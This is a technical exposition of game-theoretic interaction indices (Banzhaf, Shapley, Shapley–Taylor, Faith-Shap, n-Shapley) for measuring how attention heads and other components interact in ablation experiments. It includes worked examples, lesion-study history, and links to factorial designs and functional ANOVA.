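Both indices are 0 for two heads that do not interact, but also for two heads in MAJORITY, which interact in every context. A zero means only that the pair's second differences sum to zero under the chosen weights.

The scores of larger sets can separate the two cases. Banzhaf indices allow an analyst to reconstruct the derivative in any context:

Δ_T v(S) = Σ_{U⊆N∖T} (1/2)^|U| (−1)^|U∖S| I_B(T∪U).

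For heads 1 and 2 of MAJORITY, the sum has two terms. The pair contributes 0, and the triple contributes half of −2, with the sign reversed if head 3 is ablated. The sum is therefore correctly −1 with head 3 intact and +1 with it ablated. The pair is independent in every context only if all larger sets that contain it also have an index of 0. With 144 heads, there are 2^142 − 1 such sets, which is too many to check. An analyst can, however, sample contexts and report how much the second difference varies across them, along with its average.

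If the second difference is never negative, its values cannot cancel, so a Banzhaf or Shapley index of 0 implies that the second difference is 0 in every context. This condition can hold, for example, when the two heads are successive steps of one mechanism and nothing compensates for their loss.

Fujimoto and colleagues stress that an index of zero for three or more components means there is no *simultaneous* interaction among all of them on average, and that smaller groups among them may still interact. Suppose the score is the sum of an AND of heads 1 and 2 and an AND of heads 2 and 3. The index of the triple is 0, although head 2 has an interaction of +1 with each of the other two.

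### One scale for all contexts

The dividend, the two indices and the measurement next to the intact model all fit on one scale. Keep each component outside T intact with probability p, independently of the others, and ablate it otherwise. The expected value of the discrete derivative is

I_p(T) = Σ_{S⊆N∖T} p^|S| (1−p)^(n−|T|−|S|) Δ_T v(S) = Σ_{S⊇T} p^(|S|−|T|) m(S).

At p = 0 only the empty context remains, and I_p is the dividend m(T). At p = 1/2 every context is equally likely, and I_p is the Banzhaf index. At p = 1 everything outside T is intact, and I_p is the damage dividend up to sign. The Shapley index is the average of I_p over p from 0 to 1, because the average of p^k over that range is 1/(k+1). Fixing p at some other value gives a weighted Banzhaf index.

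The idea goes back to Owen's multilinear extension of a game. This is a function g(x_1, …, x_n) that gives the expected score when each component i is intact with probability x_i. Differentiating g once with respect to each member of T, and then setting all the probabilities to p, gives I_p(T). Grabisch and Roubens describe the Banzhaf index as this derivative at the centre of a cube and the Shapley index as its integral along the cube's main diagonal. For MAJORITY,

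g = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 − 2x_1x_2x_3,

and differentiating with respect to x_1 and x_2 leaves 1 − 2x_3. The pair's index is therefore 1 − 2p, which crosses zero exactly at the Banzhaf setting.

The table shows the index of one pair in MAJORITY and two other games. In the four-head AND, the model needs all four heads, while in the three-head OR, any one of the three is enough.

| Probability of keeping each other head | Index | MAJORITY | Four-head AND | Three-head OR |
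|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dividend | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/2 | Banzhaf | 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| 0.9 | Weighted Banzhaf | −0.8 | +0.81 | −0.1 |
| 1 | Second difference next to the intact model | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Shapley | 0 | +1/3 | −1/2 |
| From 0 to 1, density 2p | Chaining | −1/3 | +1/2 | −1/3 |

The last row is an index that Marichal and Roubens introduced in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. It can also be computed from random orders, by switching components on one at a time until T is complete and using the other components already on as the context. The last member of a pair tends to be switched on late, so this index gives more weight to contexts in which many components are intact.

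Fujimoto and colleagues prove that all these examples belong to one family. They consider indices that are weighted averages of discrete derivatives, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and depend only on the sizes of the sets. They also require that the index stay unchanged when a component that never affects the score is added. Every index that meets these conditions is an average of I_p over some distribution of p, which may differ between pairs, triples and larger sets. Adding an idle component splits each old context S into two, one with the new component and one without it, and their weights must add up to the old weight of S. Only averages over p meet this requirement no matter how many idle components are added.

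### Which contexts suit ablation

An analyst who wants to know how the intact model performs a task should set p close to 1, because a random half of the model's heads rarely contains a complete mechanism.

For any two heads in the 26-head IOI circuit, the other 24 are all intact in only about one in 17 million contexts at p = 1/2. The share is 4% when p is drawn uniformly, as in the Shapley index, 8% at p = 0.9, and 79% at p = 0.99. These figures exaggerate the problem because the mechanism doesn't need every head, but they show how much of each average comes from contexts with heads missing. The same problem affects the four-head AND, though less severely. Its heads depend on each other completely, yet the Banzhaf index for a pair is only 1/4, because at least one of the other two heads is missing in three quarters of the contexts.

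Bouchaffra's random pruning of GPT-2 showed that a model's general performance also suffers well before half its heads are gone. The damage depends on more than the number of missing heads, since the IOI circuit kept most of the logit difference without the other 118 heads. But Wang and colleagues had chosen which heads to keep and replaced the others with their mean outputs, which protected performance in a way that keeping a random half does not.

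Setting p = 1 misses the redundancy in the three-head OR. With all other heads intact, any two of its heads have a second difference of 0, because the third alone is enough to produce the output. Even at p = 0.9, the index is only −0.1. The IOI circuit has similar redundancy, since its backup heads limit the damage from ablating Name Movers. Lowering p for all heads is a poor remedy, because it also disables the heads on which the mechanism depends. It makes more sense to stay close to the intact model and deliberately ablate the suspected backups, choosing contexts instead of averaging over them.

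For pruning that removes 40% of the heads, interactions at around p = 0.6 are more relevant than those near the intact model. Butler and colleagues pruned attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using their method, which samples masks uniformly, corresponding to p = 1/2. Their Fourier coefficients are rescaled Banzhaf interactions, I_B(T) = (−2)^|T| F(T), and correspond, up to a constant factor, to the interaction effects of a factorial experiment. Their measure of fit averages the squared error over all 2^n masks with equal weight. With more than a hundred heads, a fitted function could score almost perfectly on this measure and still be wrong about every context near the intact model.

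The sign of the index can change with p, as it does for MAJORITY, so the index at any single p can mislead. Computing it at two or three values of p shows whether the conclusion depends on p.

### Early use on lesioned networks

Neuroscientists faced the same problem before interpretability researchers did. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned the traditional practice of lesioning one element at a time and concluded that even simple neuronal systems need a more rigorous analysis of multiple lesions.

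In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) treated the lesioned network as a game and used each element's Shapley value as its contribution. They applied this method, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, to a neural model of the circuit that controls lamprey swimming and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling.

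*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, defines their measure of interaction between two elements in full. The measure is the Shapley value of the two elements merged into one, minus the Shapley value of each when the other is lesioned. This is the merging formula of Grabisch and Roubens, so for pairs the measure is the Shapley interaction index. The paper cites that index as a more general measure because it also covers larger sets.

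They used the pairwise measure on the worm *C. elegans*, reanalysing experiments in which other researchers had destroyed sensory neurons with a laser. The players were eight left-right pairs of neurons. Performance was the number of times the worm reached the peak of a chemical attractant, minus the number of times it reached a control spot on the opposite side of the plate. The ASE pair contributed most for all four attractants. The ASH pair had a negative contribution, so the worms did better on average without it. The interaction between ASE and ASH was negative for three of the four attractants, because ASE contributed less when ASH was intact. Since ASH harms performance, the negative sign indicates that the pairs suppress each other's contributions, not that they are two helpful components with redundant roles.

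The data cover only 31 of the 256 possible coalitions. Kaufman and colleagues predicted the other 225 with a regression model, which explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out experiments. They argue that unbiased prediction errors tend to cancel in a Shapley value because it averages many predictions. That argument is weaker for interactions, because a regression model that systematically smooths over an interaction makes a similar error in many coalitions, and averaging does not remove it.

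The same paper contains a measured game small enough to follow by hand. The players are five yeast genes involved in DNA repair, and the score is survival after ultraviolet radiation, relative to normal yeast. The researchers had results for 21 of the 32 combinations of deleted genes and predicted the rest. After dropping small dividends, they described survival by six terms, all of which include the gene RAD18:

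| Genes that must all be intact | Dividend |
|---|---|
| RAD18, REV3 | 0.26 |
| RAD18, RAD24 | 0.17 |
| RAD18, ELG1 | 0.12 |
| RAD18, REV3, RAD24 | 0.20 |
| RAD18, REV3, ELG1 | 0.15 |
| RAD18, RAD24, ELG1 | 0.10 |

For RAD18 and REV3, the index is 0.26 + (0.20 + 0.15)p. It rises from 0.26 with the other genes deleted to 0.61 with all of them intact, and the Shapley and Banzhaf indices are both 0.435. REV3 and RAD24 have no pairwise dividend, but their index is 0.20p because they interact when RAD18 is intact. All six dividends are positive, so in this simplified description the choice of p affects the sizes of the interactions but never makes one negative.

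Multi-perturbation analysis has since been applied to much larger artificial networks. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues used it on models ranging from small multi-layer perceptrons to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. For each unit, the analysis produces a map of its contributions to every element of the model's output, such as a pixel or a logit. Software for the method also includes a function for pairwise analysis. According to its documentation page, *Network interaction 2d*, the function returns a symmetric matrix with one interaction for each pair, but it accepts only games whose outcome is a single number. Because the Shapley interaction index is linear in v, an analyst could work around this software restriction by computing the index for each logit separately, which would give a map for every pair of units.

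## Indices whose scores add up to the total

Shapley values divide v(N) − v(∅) among the components with nothing left over. An analyst who also wants scores for pairs might like the whole list, singles and pairs together, to divide the same total. If an index scores every set of up to k components, efficiency means

Σ_{T⊆N, 1≤|T|≤k} I(T) = v(N) − v(∅).

The Shapley interaction index meets this condition only when its interaction scores happen to sum to 0. Its scores for single components are their Shapley values, which already add up to the total, so any interaction scores are added to a sum that is already complete. In AND, the components score 1/2 each and the pair scores 1, which gives a sum of 2 for a model whose total is 1. In OR, the components score 1/2 each and the pair scores −1, which gives 0 instead of 1. MAJORITY meets the condition at k = 2 because its pairs score 0, but including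 the triple's −2 brings the sum to −1.

The excess grows with the size of the interaction. If a model needs all t heads in a group, each pair has a Shapley interaction of 1/(t − 1), and the pairs together add up to t/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues call these scores inflated. They also computed the sum of all Shapley interaction scores for majority games with increasing numbers of players. The sum alternates in sign and grows in magnitude without limit, although the score to be divided is always 1.

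The dividends of all sets add up to the total, but there are 2^n − 1 of them. An efficient index that scores only sets of up to k components has to include the dividends of larger sets in those scores. Three indices do this in different ways.

### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of size k and correct the scores of smaller sets. (The "n" in the name is their symbol for the maximum order, which is k here.) For k = 2, a pair keeps its score I_Sh({i,j}), and a single component gets its Shapley value minus half of its pair scores:

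φ_i − (1/2) Σ_{j≠i} I_Sh({i,j}).

Each pair score now enters the sum once in full and leaves it again in two halves, one for each member, so only the Shapley values remain. For k = 3, a triple's score enters once, the three pairs inside it each lose half of it, and its three members each get one sixth of it back: 1 − 3/2 + 1/2 = 0. For any k, the score of a set S is

Σ_{K⊆N∖S, |K|≤k−|S|} B_|K| · I_Sh(S∪K),

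where B_0 = 1, B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6, B_3 = 0 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence whose defining property is exactly this cancellation. At k = 1 the scores are the Shapley values, and at k = n they are the dividends.

In MAJORITY the pairs score 0, so the singles keep their Shapley value of 1/3. In the four-head AND, each pair has a Shapley interaction of 1/3 and each head has a Shapley value of 1/4. Each head belongs to three pairs, so its corrected score is 1/4 − (1/2)(3 × 1/3) = −1/4. The scores of the four heads and six pairs add up to 4 × (−1/4) + 6 × 1/3 = 1.

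### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues leave the scores below order k as plain dividends. Sets of size k absorb everything else: the dividend of each larger set T is split equally among all its subsets of size k. For |S| = k,

I(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / C(|T|, k).

Switching components on in random order gives the same numbers. For each pair, the analyst computes the second difference with only the components that come before both members already on, then averages over orders. In the four-head AND, this second difference is 1 if the pair comes last and 0 otherwise. Each of the six pairs comes last in one sixth of the orders, so each scores 1/6, and the single heads score 0. In MAJORITY, the singles also score 0, and each pair gets its own dividend plus a third of the triple's, which is 1 + (−2)/3 = 1/3.

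The "Taylor" in the Shapley-Taylor index refers to the Taylor series of Owen's multilinear extension, expanded around the point where every component is ablated. The terms below order k are the dividends, and the remainder gives the scores of order k.

The scores add up to the total for every order, not just on average, so they also add up under any other distribution over orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* uses this fact to generalize the index. For example, an analyst could draw only orders that switch on suspected backup heads last, so that the other pairs are measured with the backups off. However, heads with identical effects may then no longer get identical scores.

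### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from prediction. Adding up the scores of all sets inside a coalition S should come close to v(S), so they choose the scores that minimize

Σ_S μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} I(T) ]²,

where the weight μ(S) determines how much an error on coalition S matters. For coalitions other than ∅ and N, Faith-Shap uses

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ].

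The weights of ∅ and N are infinite, so the fit must match the values of both sets exactly, which makes the index efficient. For k = 1, the best fit gives the Shapley values.

All heads in MAJORITY are alike, so the only unknowns are a, the value for each head, and b, the value for each pair. For the intact model, 3a + 3b must equal 1. With one head intact, the fitted score is a and the true score is 0. With two intact, the fitted score is 2a + b = a + 1/3 and the true score is 1. All six of these coalitions have equal weight, so a minimizes a² + (2/3 − a)², which gives a = 1/3 and b = 0.

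For the four-head AND, the scores must satisfy 4a + 6b = 1, and the true score is 0 for every coalition except the full one. The table lists the prediction for each coalition size, with b eliminated.

| Intact heads | Coalitions | Weight of each | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | a |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 4a/3 + 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | a + 1/2 |

The weighted error is a² + (3/4)(4a/3 + 1/6)² + (a + 1/2)². Setting half its derivative to zero gives 10a/3 + 2/3 = 0, so a = −1/5 and b = (1 + 4/5)/6 = 3/10.

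### The three indices compared

| Scores at k = 2 | MAJORITY: single, pair | Four-head AND: single, pair | Sum in the four-head AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3, 0 | 1/4, 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley values | 1/3, 0 | −1/4, 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/3, 0 | −1/5, 3/10 | 1 |

With two components and k = 2, all three efficient indices equal the dividends. With three components, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap still agree at k = 2, so they give the same scores for MAJORITY. The four-head AND is the smallest pure interaction for which all three indices give different scores.

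The single-head scores in that game are negative because the six positive pair scores add up to more than the total of 1, and the single scores must offset the excess. They shouldn't be read as evidence that a head lowers the output, since no head in an AND ever does.

This overshoot depends strongly on the index when many components interact. If GPT-2 small needed all 144 of its heads, the scores for pairs would add up to +72 and those for single heads to −71 under n-Shapley values, to about +2.96 and −1.96 under Faith-Shap, and to 1 and 0 under Shapley–Taylor. A statement such as "pairs account for 80% of the score" is therefore meaningless without the index. In MAJORITY, pairs account for all of the score under Shapley–Taylor and for none of it under n-Shapley values or Faith-Shap.

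It also needs the value of k. The next table shows the four-head AND at each maximum order.

| k | n-Shapley: single, pair, triple | Shapley–Taylor: single, pair, triple | Faith-Shap: single, pair, triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | −1/4, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 | −1/5, 3/10 |
| 3 | 0, −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/20, −1/5, 1/2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 (all four heads: 1) | 0, 0, 0 (all four heads: 1) | 0, 0, 0 (all four heads: 1) |

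Under n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap, a pair's score changes from positive to negative when the analyst adds triples to the list, although the game is unchanged and contains no redundancy. A Shapley–Taylor score changes only once, when k first exceeds the size of the set.

### The dispute over axioms

All three indices are linear, symmetric and efficient, and they assign zero to any interaction involving a component that never affects the score. For single components, only the Shapley value meets these conditions, but for k above 1, many indices do. The two camps disagree about which further conditions to require.

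Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom, which says that in a pure interaction of T, any set with fewer members than both T and k scores 0. If T has more than k members, then sets with fewer than k members score 0, as do sets containing a component outside T. The scores must add up to 1, so the subsets of T with exactly k members share this total, and by symmetry they share it equally. Since every game is a weighted sum of pure interactions, linearity then determines the scores in all games.

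*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) splits this axiom into a weaker and a stronger requirement. Under the weaker one, a pure interaction of at most k components must not be credited to any smaller set. All three indices satisfy this, so they differ only in how they credit interactions of more than k components. Under the stronger requirement, those interactions are credited entirely to sets of size k.

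Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for the axiom using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. They expect a score of 1 for each feature and c/3 for each pair, which is what Shapley–Taylor gives. The Shapley interaction index gives c/2 for each pair, and subtracting half of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value leaves it with 1 − c/6. (The paper reports 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its definition.) If c is above 6, a feature that only raises the output gets a negative score. Faith-Shap, which appeared later, also gives c/2 and 1 − c/6, so the objection applies to it too.

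Tsai and colleagues reply that the axiom makes lower-order scores less informative. A Shapley–Taylor score for a set smaller than k depends only on results with everything outside the set absent. Their example is a task for 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing, and a larger group of s people achieves s − p·s(s − 1)/2, because each pair loses p through friction. They consider a score near 1 for each person and near −p for each pair reasonable. At p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 for a person and −0.091 for a pair, while Shapley–Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, so friction looks like synergy. At p = 0.2, the full group achieves 0, and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0. The n-Shapley values lie in between, with 0.5 for a person and 0 for a pair at p = 0.1, and 0.5 and −0.1 at p = 0.2.

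The example is effective partly because only the 11 one-person groups, out of 2,048 possible groups, depart from the simple formula, and Shapley–Taylor takes its single scores from those groups. The paper's other example, about a family that builds wind turbines, also has an exceptional value for one person acting alone. The larger groups in that example show a slight synergy, and the pair score is 0.07 under Faith-Shap and −0.29 under Shapley–Taylor. The underlying complaint is still sound, because the pair scores must offset any errors in the single scores to reach the total. It is more serious for network components than for words, since a network with only one intact head is far from its normal state.

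Tsai and colleagues instead propose faithfulness, meaning that the scores should come from a best fit to the value function. They present this as a natural requirement, unlike the axioms behind competing indices.

But the best fit depends on how the coalitions are weighted. Tsai and colleagues prove that a fit with finite weights on all coalitions is linear and symmetric and ignores irrelevant components only if its weights belong to a family with two free parameters. Equal weights belong to this family and give the Faith-Banzhaf index, whose scores for the largest sets are the ordinary Banzhaf interactions. This index isn't efficient, and in the four-head AND at k = 2 it predicts 0.69 for the intact model instead of 1. Tsai and colleagues also prove that a fit is efficient exactly when ∅ and N have infinite weight. Adding the other conditions leaves only the weights of Faith-Shap.

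The axioms determine the weights, which may not emphasize the states an analyst cares about. With 144 heads, about 54% of the finite weight in Faith-Shap falls on coalitions with at most ten heads intact or at most ten ablated, split equally between the two groups. An analyst of the intact model has no use for coalitions where nearly every head is ablated, yet errors on them affect the scores as much as errors on the nearly intact ones.

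"Faithful" also means only the closest fit among polynomials of degree k. In MAJORITY, the best quadratic fit is a straight line that predicts one third of the full score for each intact head. It is wrong by 1/3 on all six partial coalitions, and its pair scores are 0 even though no head does anything alone. In the four-head AND, the Faith-Shap scores predict 0.3 with three heads intact, where the true score is 0. Shapley–Taylor predicts 0.5 there but is exactly right with one head intact.

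### Choosing an index for ablation experiments

The pair scores of all three indices at k = 2 are averages of the second difference over contexts, like those in the previous section. If each other component is intact with probability p, the indices differ in how they distribute p between 0 and 1:

| Index at k = 2 | Density of p | Mean of p |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2(1 − p) | 1/3 |
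| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p) | 1/2 |

None of these indices concentrates on contexts near the intact model, and Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to contexts near the fully ablated one. An analyst can reverse this weighting by applying Shapley–Taylor to the damage d instead of the value v. Each single score is then the damage from ablating that component alone, which most ablation studies already measure. The density for pairs becomes 2p, so the pair scores are the chaining index of Marichal and Roubens with its sign reversed. The total is the same, because d(N) = v(N) − v(∅). In the four-head AND, each head has a damage of 1 and each of the six pairs scores −1/2, which gives 4 − 3 = 1.

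Switching from v to d makes less difference to the other two indices. At k = 2, their scores for v and for d describe the same fitted function, but the scores for v start from all components ablated and the scores for d start from all components intact. In the four-head AND, the Faith-Shap scores for d are 7/10 for each head and −3/10 for each pair. They predict a damage of 0.7 when one head is ablated, which agrees with the value of 0.3 that the scores for v predict when three heads are intact.

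The Shapley–Taylor index computed on damage suits a study that reports ordinary ablation results and accounts for the rest in pairs. Faith-Shap is better for a short formula that predicts the scores of untested coalitions across the whole range, and analysts can estimate it by regression on a sample of coalitions. The n-Shapley values show what makes up a Shapley value, since adding half of each of a component's pair scores to its single score gives its Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to draw one stacked bar for each feature, with a segment for each order.

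Efficiency is little help in determining whether two particular heads compensate for each other, because when scores must add up to a total, the pair's score also depends on interactions with other heads.

### Generalized additive models

The three indices agree when the model has no interactions larger than k. Under each index, a set's score is its own dividend plus a weighted sum of the dividends of sets larger than k, which are all zero in this case. If the indices disagree, the model must therefore have interactions larger than k, but they can also agree when such interactions exist, because the larger interactions can cancel.

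Bordt and von Luxburg connect these indices with generalized additive models, which statisticians use because they are easy to read. A model of order 1 is a sum of curves, one for each input feature. A model of order 2 adds terms for pairs of features, and so on. They prove that all three indices of order k recover the terms of any such model of order k or lower, as long as the values that replace missing features do not depend on the features that remain. To check the case k = 1, they trained a model without interactions on US census data to predict long commutes, then estimated Shapley values with standard software. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

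Without the condition on replacement values, an additive model can appear to have interactions. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If an analyst replaces a missing feature with its expected value given the other, which is ρx₁ for x₂ and ρx₂ for x₁, the dividends become (1 + ρ)x₁, (1 + ρ)x₂ and −ρ(x₁ + x₂). The last term is an interaction that comes from the correlation in the data, and it disappears if each replacement ignores the other feature. The same would happen inside a network if an analyst replaced an ablated head's output with a prediction from the intact heads.

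Conversely, every way of writing f as a sum of terms for sets of features corresponds to some value function whose dividends are those terms. How much of f's output counts as interaction therefore depends on both f and the rule for removing features.

A model can have large interactions and still be easy to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found interactions of very high order in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case using the most similar training examples. A person can follow such a decision by inspecting those examples, without using interaction scores.

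### Results on input features

So far, researchers have mostly applied these indices to inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed pairwise Shapley–Taylor scores on a hundred test sentences for a network that classifies film reviews. They limited the computation by first selecting each sentence's most influential words with another attribution method. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and the word it negates accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the output. In another review, they found a less obvious interaction of 0.48 between "crisp" and the "A" before it, which they attribute to the position of "crisp" at the start of the review. In a model of Boston house prices, most of the influential pairs had interactions opposite in sign to the features' individual effects. The researchers suspect this is because correlated features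 act as substitutes.

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a model trained for the same kind of task, BERT, which reads text in both directions. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had negative scores, while the pair scored +0.818. In a review that called something "the only good element" of a poor film, "only" and "good" each had positive scores, but the pair scored −0.375. These results match what a reader would expect, which is reassuring, but they are a weak test because the researchers picked the examples for being interesting.

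Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested for patterns across a whole corpus instead. They asked whether the tokens that interact in a language model are the ones that linguistics would group together. Their models were GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing ones. They took sentences from Wikipedia, cut them to 50 tokens, and removed tokens by substituting the padding token that normally fills empty space. For two tokens A and B, the score was

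‖ φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A,B) ‖ / ‖ φ(∅) ‖,

where φ(A) is the vector of output probabilities with A removed and φ(∅) is the vector with nothing removed.

This measure is called a Shapley–Taylor index, but it lacks the properties that define one. It uses one context, the intact sentence, instead of averaging over orderings, and its scores do not add up to the total. Taking the length of the vector also removes the sign, so a high score can mean synergy, redundancy or a mixture of the two across the vocabulary.

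Distance had the largest effect. In both models, two tokens interacted less the further they were from each other and from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs with the same distances to test for an effect of grammar. They measured syntactic distance as the number of steps between two tokens in a tree that links each word to the word it modifies. Every statistically significant correlation between this distance and the interaction score was negative, so syntactically closer tokens interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for tokens far apart in the sentence.

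Idioms and other fixed expressions gave a similar result. The meaning of a phrase like "break a leg" does not follow from the separate meanings of its words, so a model should combine them non-additively. Tokens within such expressions interacted more than average at all distances in BERT, but only at larger distances in GPT-2. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that models like BERT learn more hierarchical interactions. But they tested only one model of each type, so we cannot tell whether the training task or some other difference between GPT-2 and BERT explains the result.

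In a multilingual model tested on English, German and Turkish text, two tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens did on average. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that removing one of the tokens changes little because it is easy to guess from the rest of the word. Two closely related parts can therefore have a low interaction score.

They found similar patterns in speech and image models. In a speech model, neighbouring sounds interacted more at the boundary between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants, which is consistent with the observation in phonetics that surrounding consonants affect how a vowel sounds. In image classifiers, pixels on the edge of an object interacted less with their neighbours than other pixels did.

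Singhvi and colleagues did not study interactions among a model's internal features, and they recommend that future work account for the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues later applied the same combination of four outputs to pairs of ablated heads, but kept its sign.

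## Functional ANOVA and factorial experiments on components

Running a network with different combinations of components ablated is a factorial experiment, the standard statistical method for studying interactions. Each component is a factor with two levels, intact and ablated. A full factorial design tests all 2^n combinations of n components, as Yang did with the 256 coalitions of eight heads.

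The main effect of component i is the average score over all runs with i intact, minus the average over all runs with i ablated. The interaction effect of i and j is half the difference between the effect of i when j is intact and its effect when j is ablated. For any set T, let z_i(S) be +1 if component i is intact in S and −1 if it is ablated. Then

effect(T) = 2^(1−n) Σ_{S⊆N} v(S) · Π_{i∈T} z_i(S).

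If the output is the AND of two heads, each head has a main effect of 1/2 and the pair has an interaction effect of 1/2. If the output is their OR, the main effects are the same but the interaction effect is −1/2. A full factorial experiment uses every run to estimate every effect, so with eight heads, each main effect compares the average of the 128 runs where the head is intact with the average of the 128 runs where it is ablated. Ablating one head from the intact model compares only two runs.

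The calculation assumes that each factor is one head. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector, and an output projection then mixes them. Zeroing a head's 64 entries before the projection removes that head, but after the projection any 64 entries contain a mixture of all 12 heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing before and after the projection on a copying task in this model. The effects measured by the two procedures had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

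*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a factorial study of prompts, uses "three-way interaction" more loosely, to mean the result of changing three factors together, minus the baseline and the three effects measured in isolation. This residual includes the pair interactions. For the ablation of all three heads in MAJORITY, it is 1 − 0 = 1, the sum of +3 from the pairs' damage dividends and −2 from the triple's.

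### Fourier coefficients and Banzhaf interactions

Factorial effects are the Fourier coefficients F(T) in different units. The product of the z_i(S) over T equals (−1)^|T| (−1)^{|S∩T|}, so

effect(T) = 2 (−1)^|T| F(T).

Mathematicians also call this the Walsh–Hadamard transform. Because an intact component enters F with a minus sign, a helpful component has a negative coefficient.

The conversion to Banzhaf interactions given earlier follows from writing out the discrete derivative in their definition:

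I_B(T) = 2^(|T|−n) Σ_{S⊆N∖T} Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v(S∪L).

Each coalition R = S∪L appears exactly once in this double sum, with L = R∩T. The sum therefore becomes

I_B(T) = 2^(|T|−n) (−1)^|T| Σ_{R⊆N} (−1)^{|R∩T|} v(R) = (−2)^|T| F(T).

Butler and colleagues' conversion table gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(T), which is right only when T contains a single component. For the pair in AND, it would give −1/2 instead of +1. This looks like a misprint for (−2)^|T| F(T), because the table's Faith-Banzhaf formula reduces to that expression for the largest sets.

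| Game | F: empty set, single, pair, triple | Banzhaf: single, pair, triple |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1 |
| OR | 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 | 1/2, −1 |
| MAJORITY | 1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, −2 |

The same conversion table explains why AND and OR have identical Shapley values. The formula is

φ_i = −2 Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} F(T) / |T|.

Only sets with an odd number of members contribute, so the formula gives the same result for AND and OR, which differ only in the coefficients of the pair and the empty set. For MAJORITY, it gives −2(−1/4 + 1/12) = 1/3.

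### Variance shares

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function into an average, a term for each variable, a term for each pair, and so on. Wassily Hoeffding published the idea in 1948. Ilya Sobol' later used it to measure how much each input contributes to a function's variance, and Giles Hooker applied it to machine-learning models in 2004.

For components, the variables are their on/off states. Draw a coalition R at random. The term for T is the expected score given the states of T's members, minus the terms for all smaller subsets:

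g_T(S) = E[ v(R) | R∩T = S∩T ] − Σ_{L⊊T} g_L(S).

Suppose all eight coalitions of MAJORITY are equally likely, so the average score is 1/2. If head 1 is intact, the expected score is 3/4, so its term is +1/4. If it is ablated, its term is −1/4. With heads 1 and 2 both intact, the score is always 1, so the pair's term is 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The pair's term is also 0 in its other three states. With all three heads intact, the triple's term is 1 − 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4.

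When components are ablated independently, the functional ANOVA terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the score. If all coalitions are equally likely, the term g_T has variance F(T)². In MAJORITY, the score has variance 1/4. The main effect of each of the three heads contributes 1/16, as does the three-way interaction, so main effects account for three quarters of the variance, the three-way interaction for one quarter and pairwise interactions for none.

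These shares do not show how many heads a mechanism needs. In the four-head AND, any smaller group of heads scores zero, so the dividends assign the whole score to the set of four. But every non-empty set has the same squared coefficient, 1/256, so main effects get 4/15 of the variance, pairs 6/15, triples 4/15 and the four-way term only 1/15.

Squaring the coefficients also removes their signs. In both AND and OR, each head has a third of the variance and the pair has the remaining third. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a high interaction share whether components depend on each other or replace each other. This limits a result from Butler and colleagues, who applied the split to attention heads in three groups of layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set ablated heads to zero and used accuracy on history questions as the value function. Interactions, especially those within a layer,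 had a markedly larger share of the squared Fourier coefficients in the deeper layers. This could come from late heads that duplicate each other or that work together. The coefficients also come from a model fitted to a sample of coalitions, so the split describes the fitted model.

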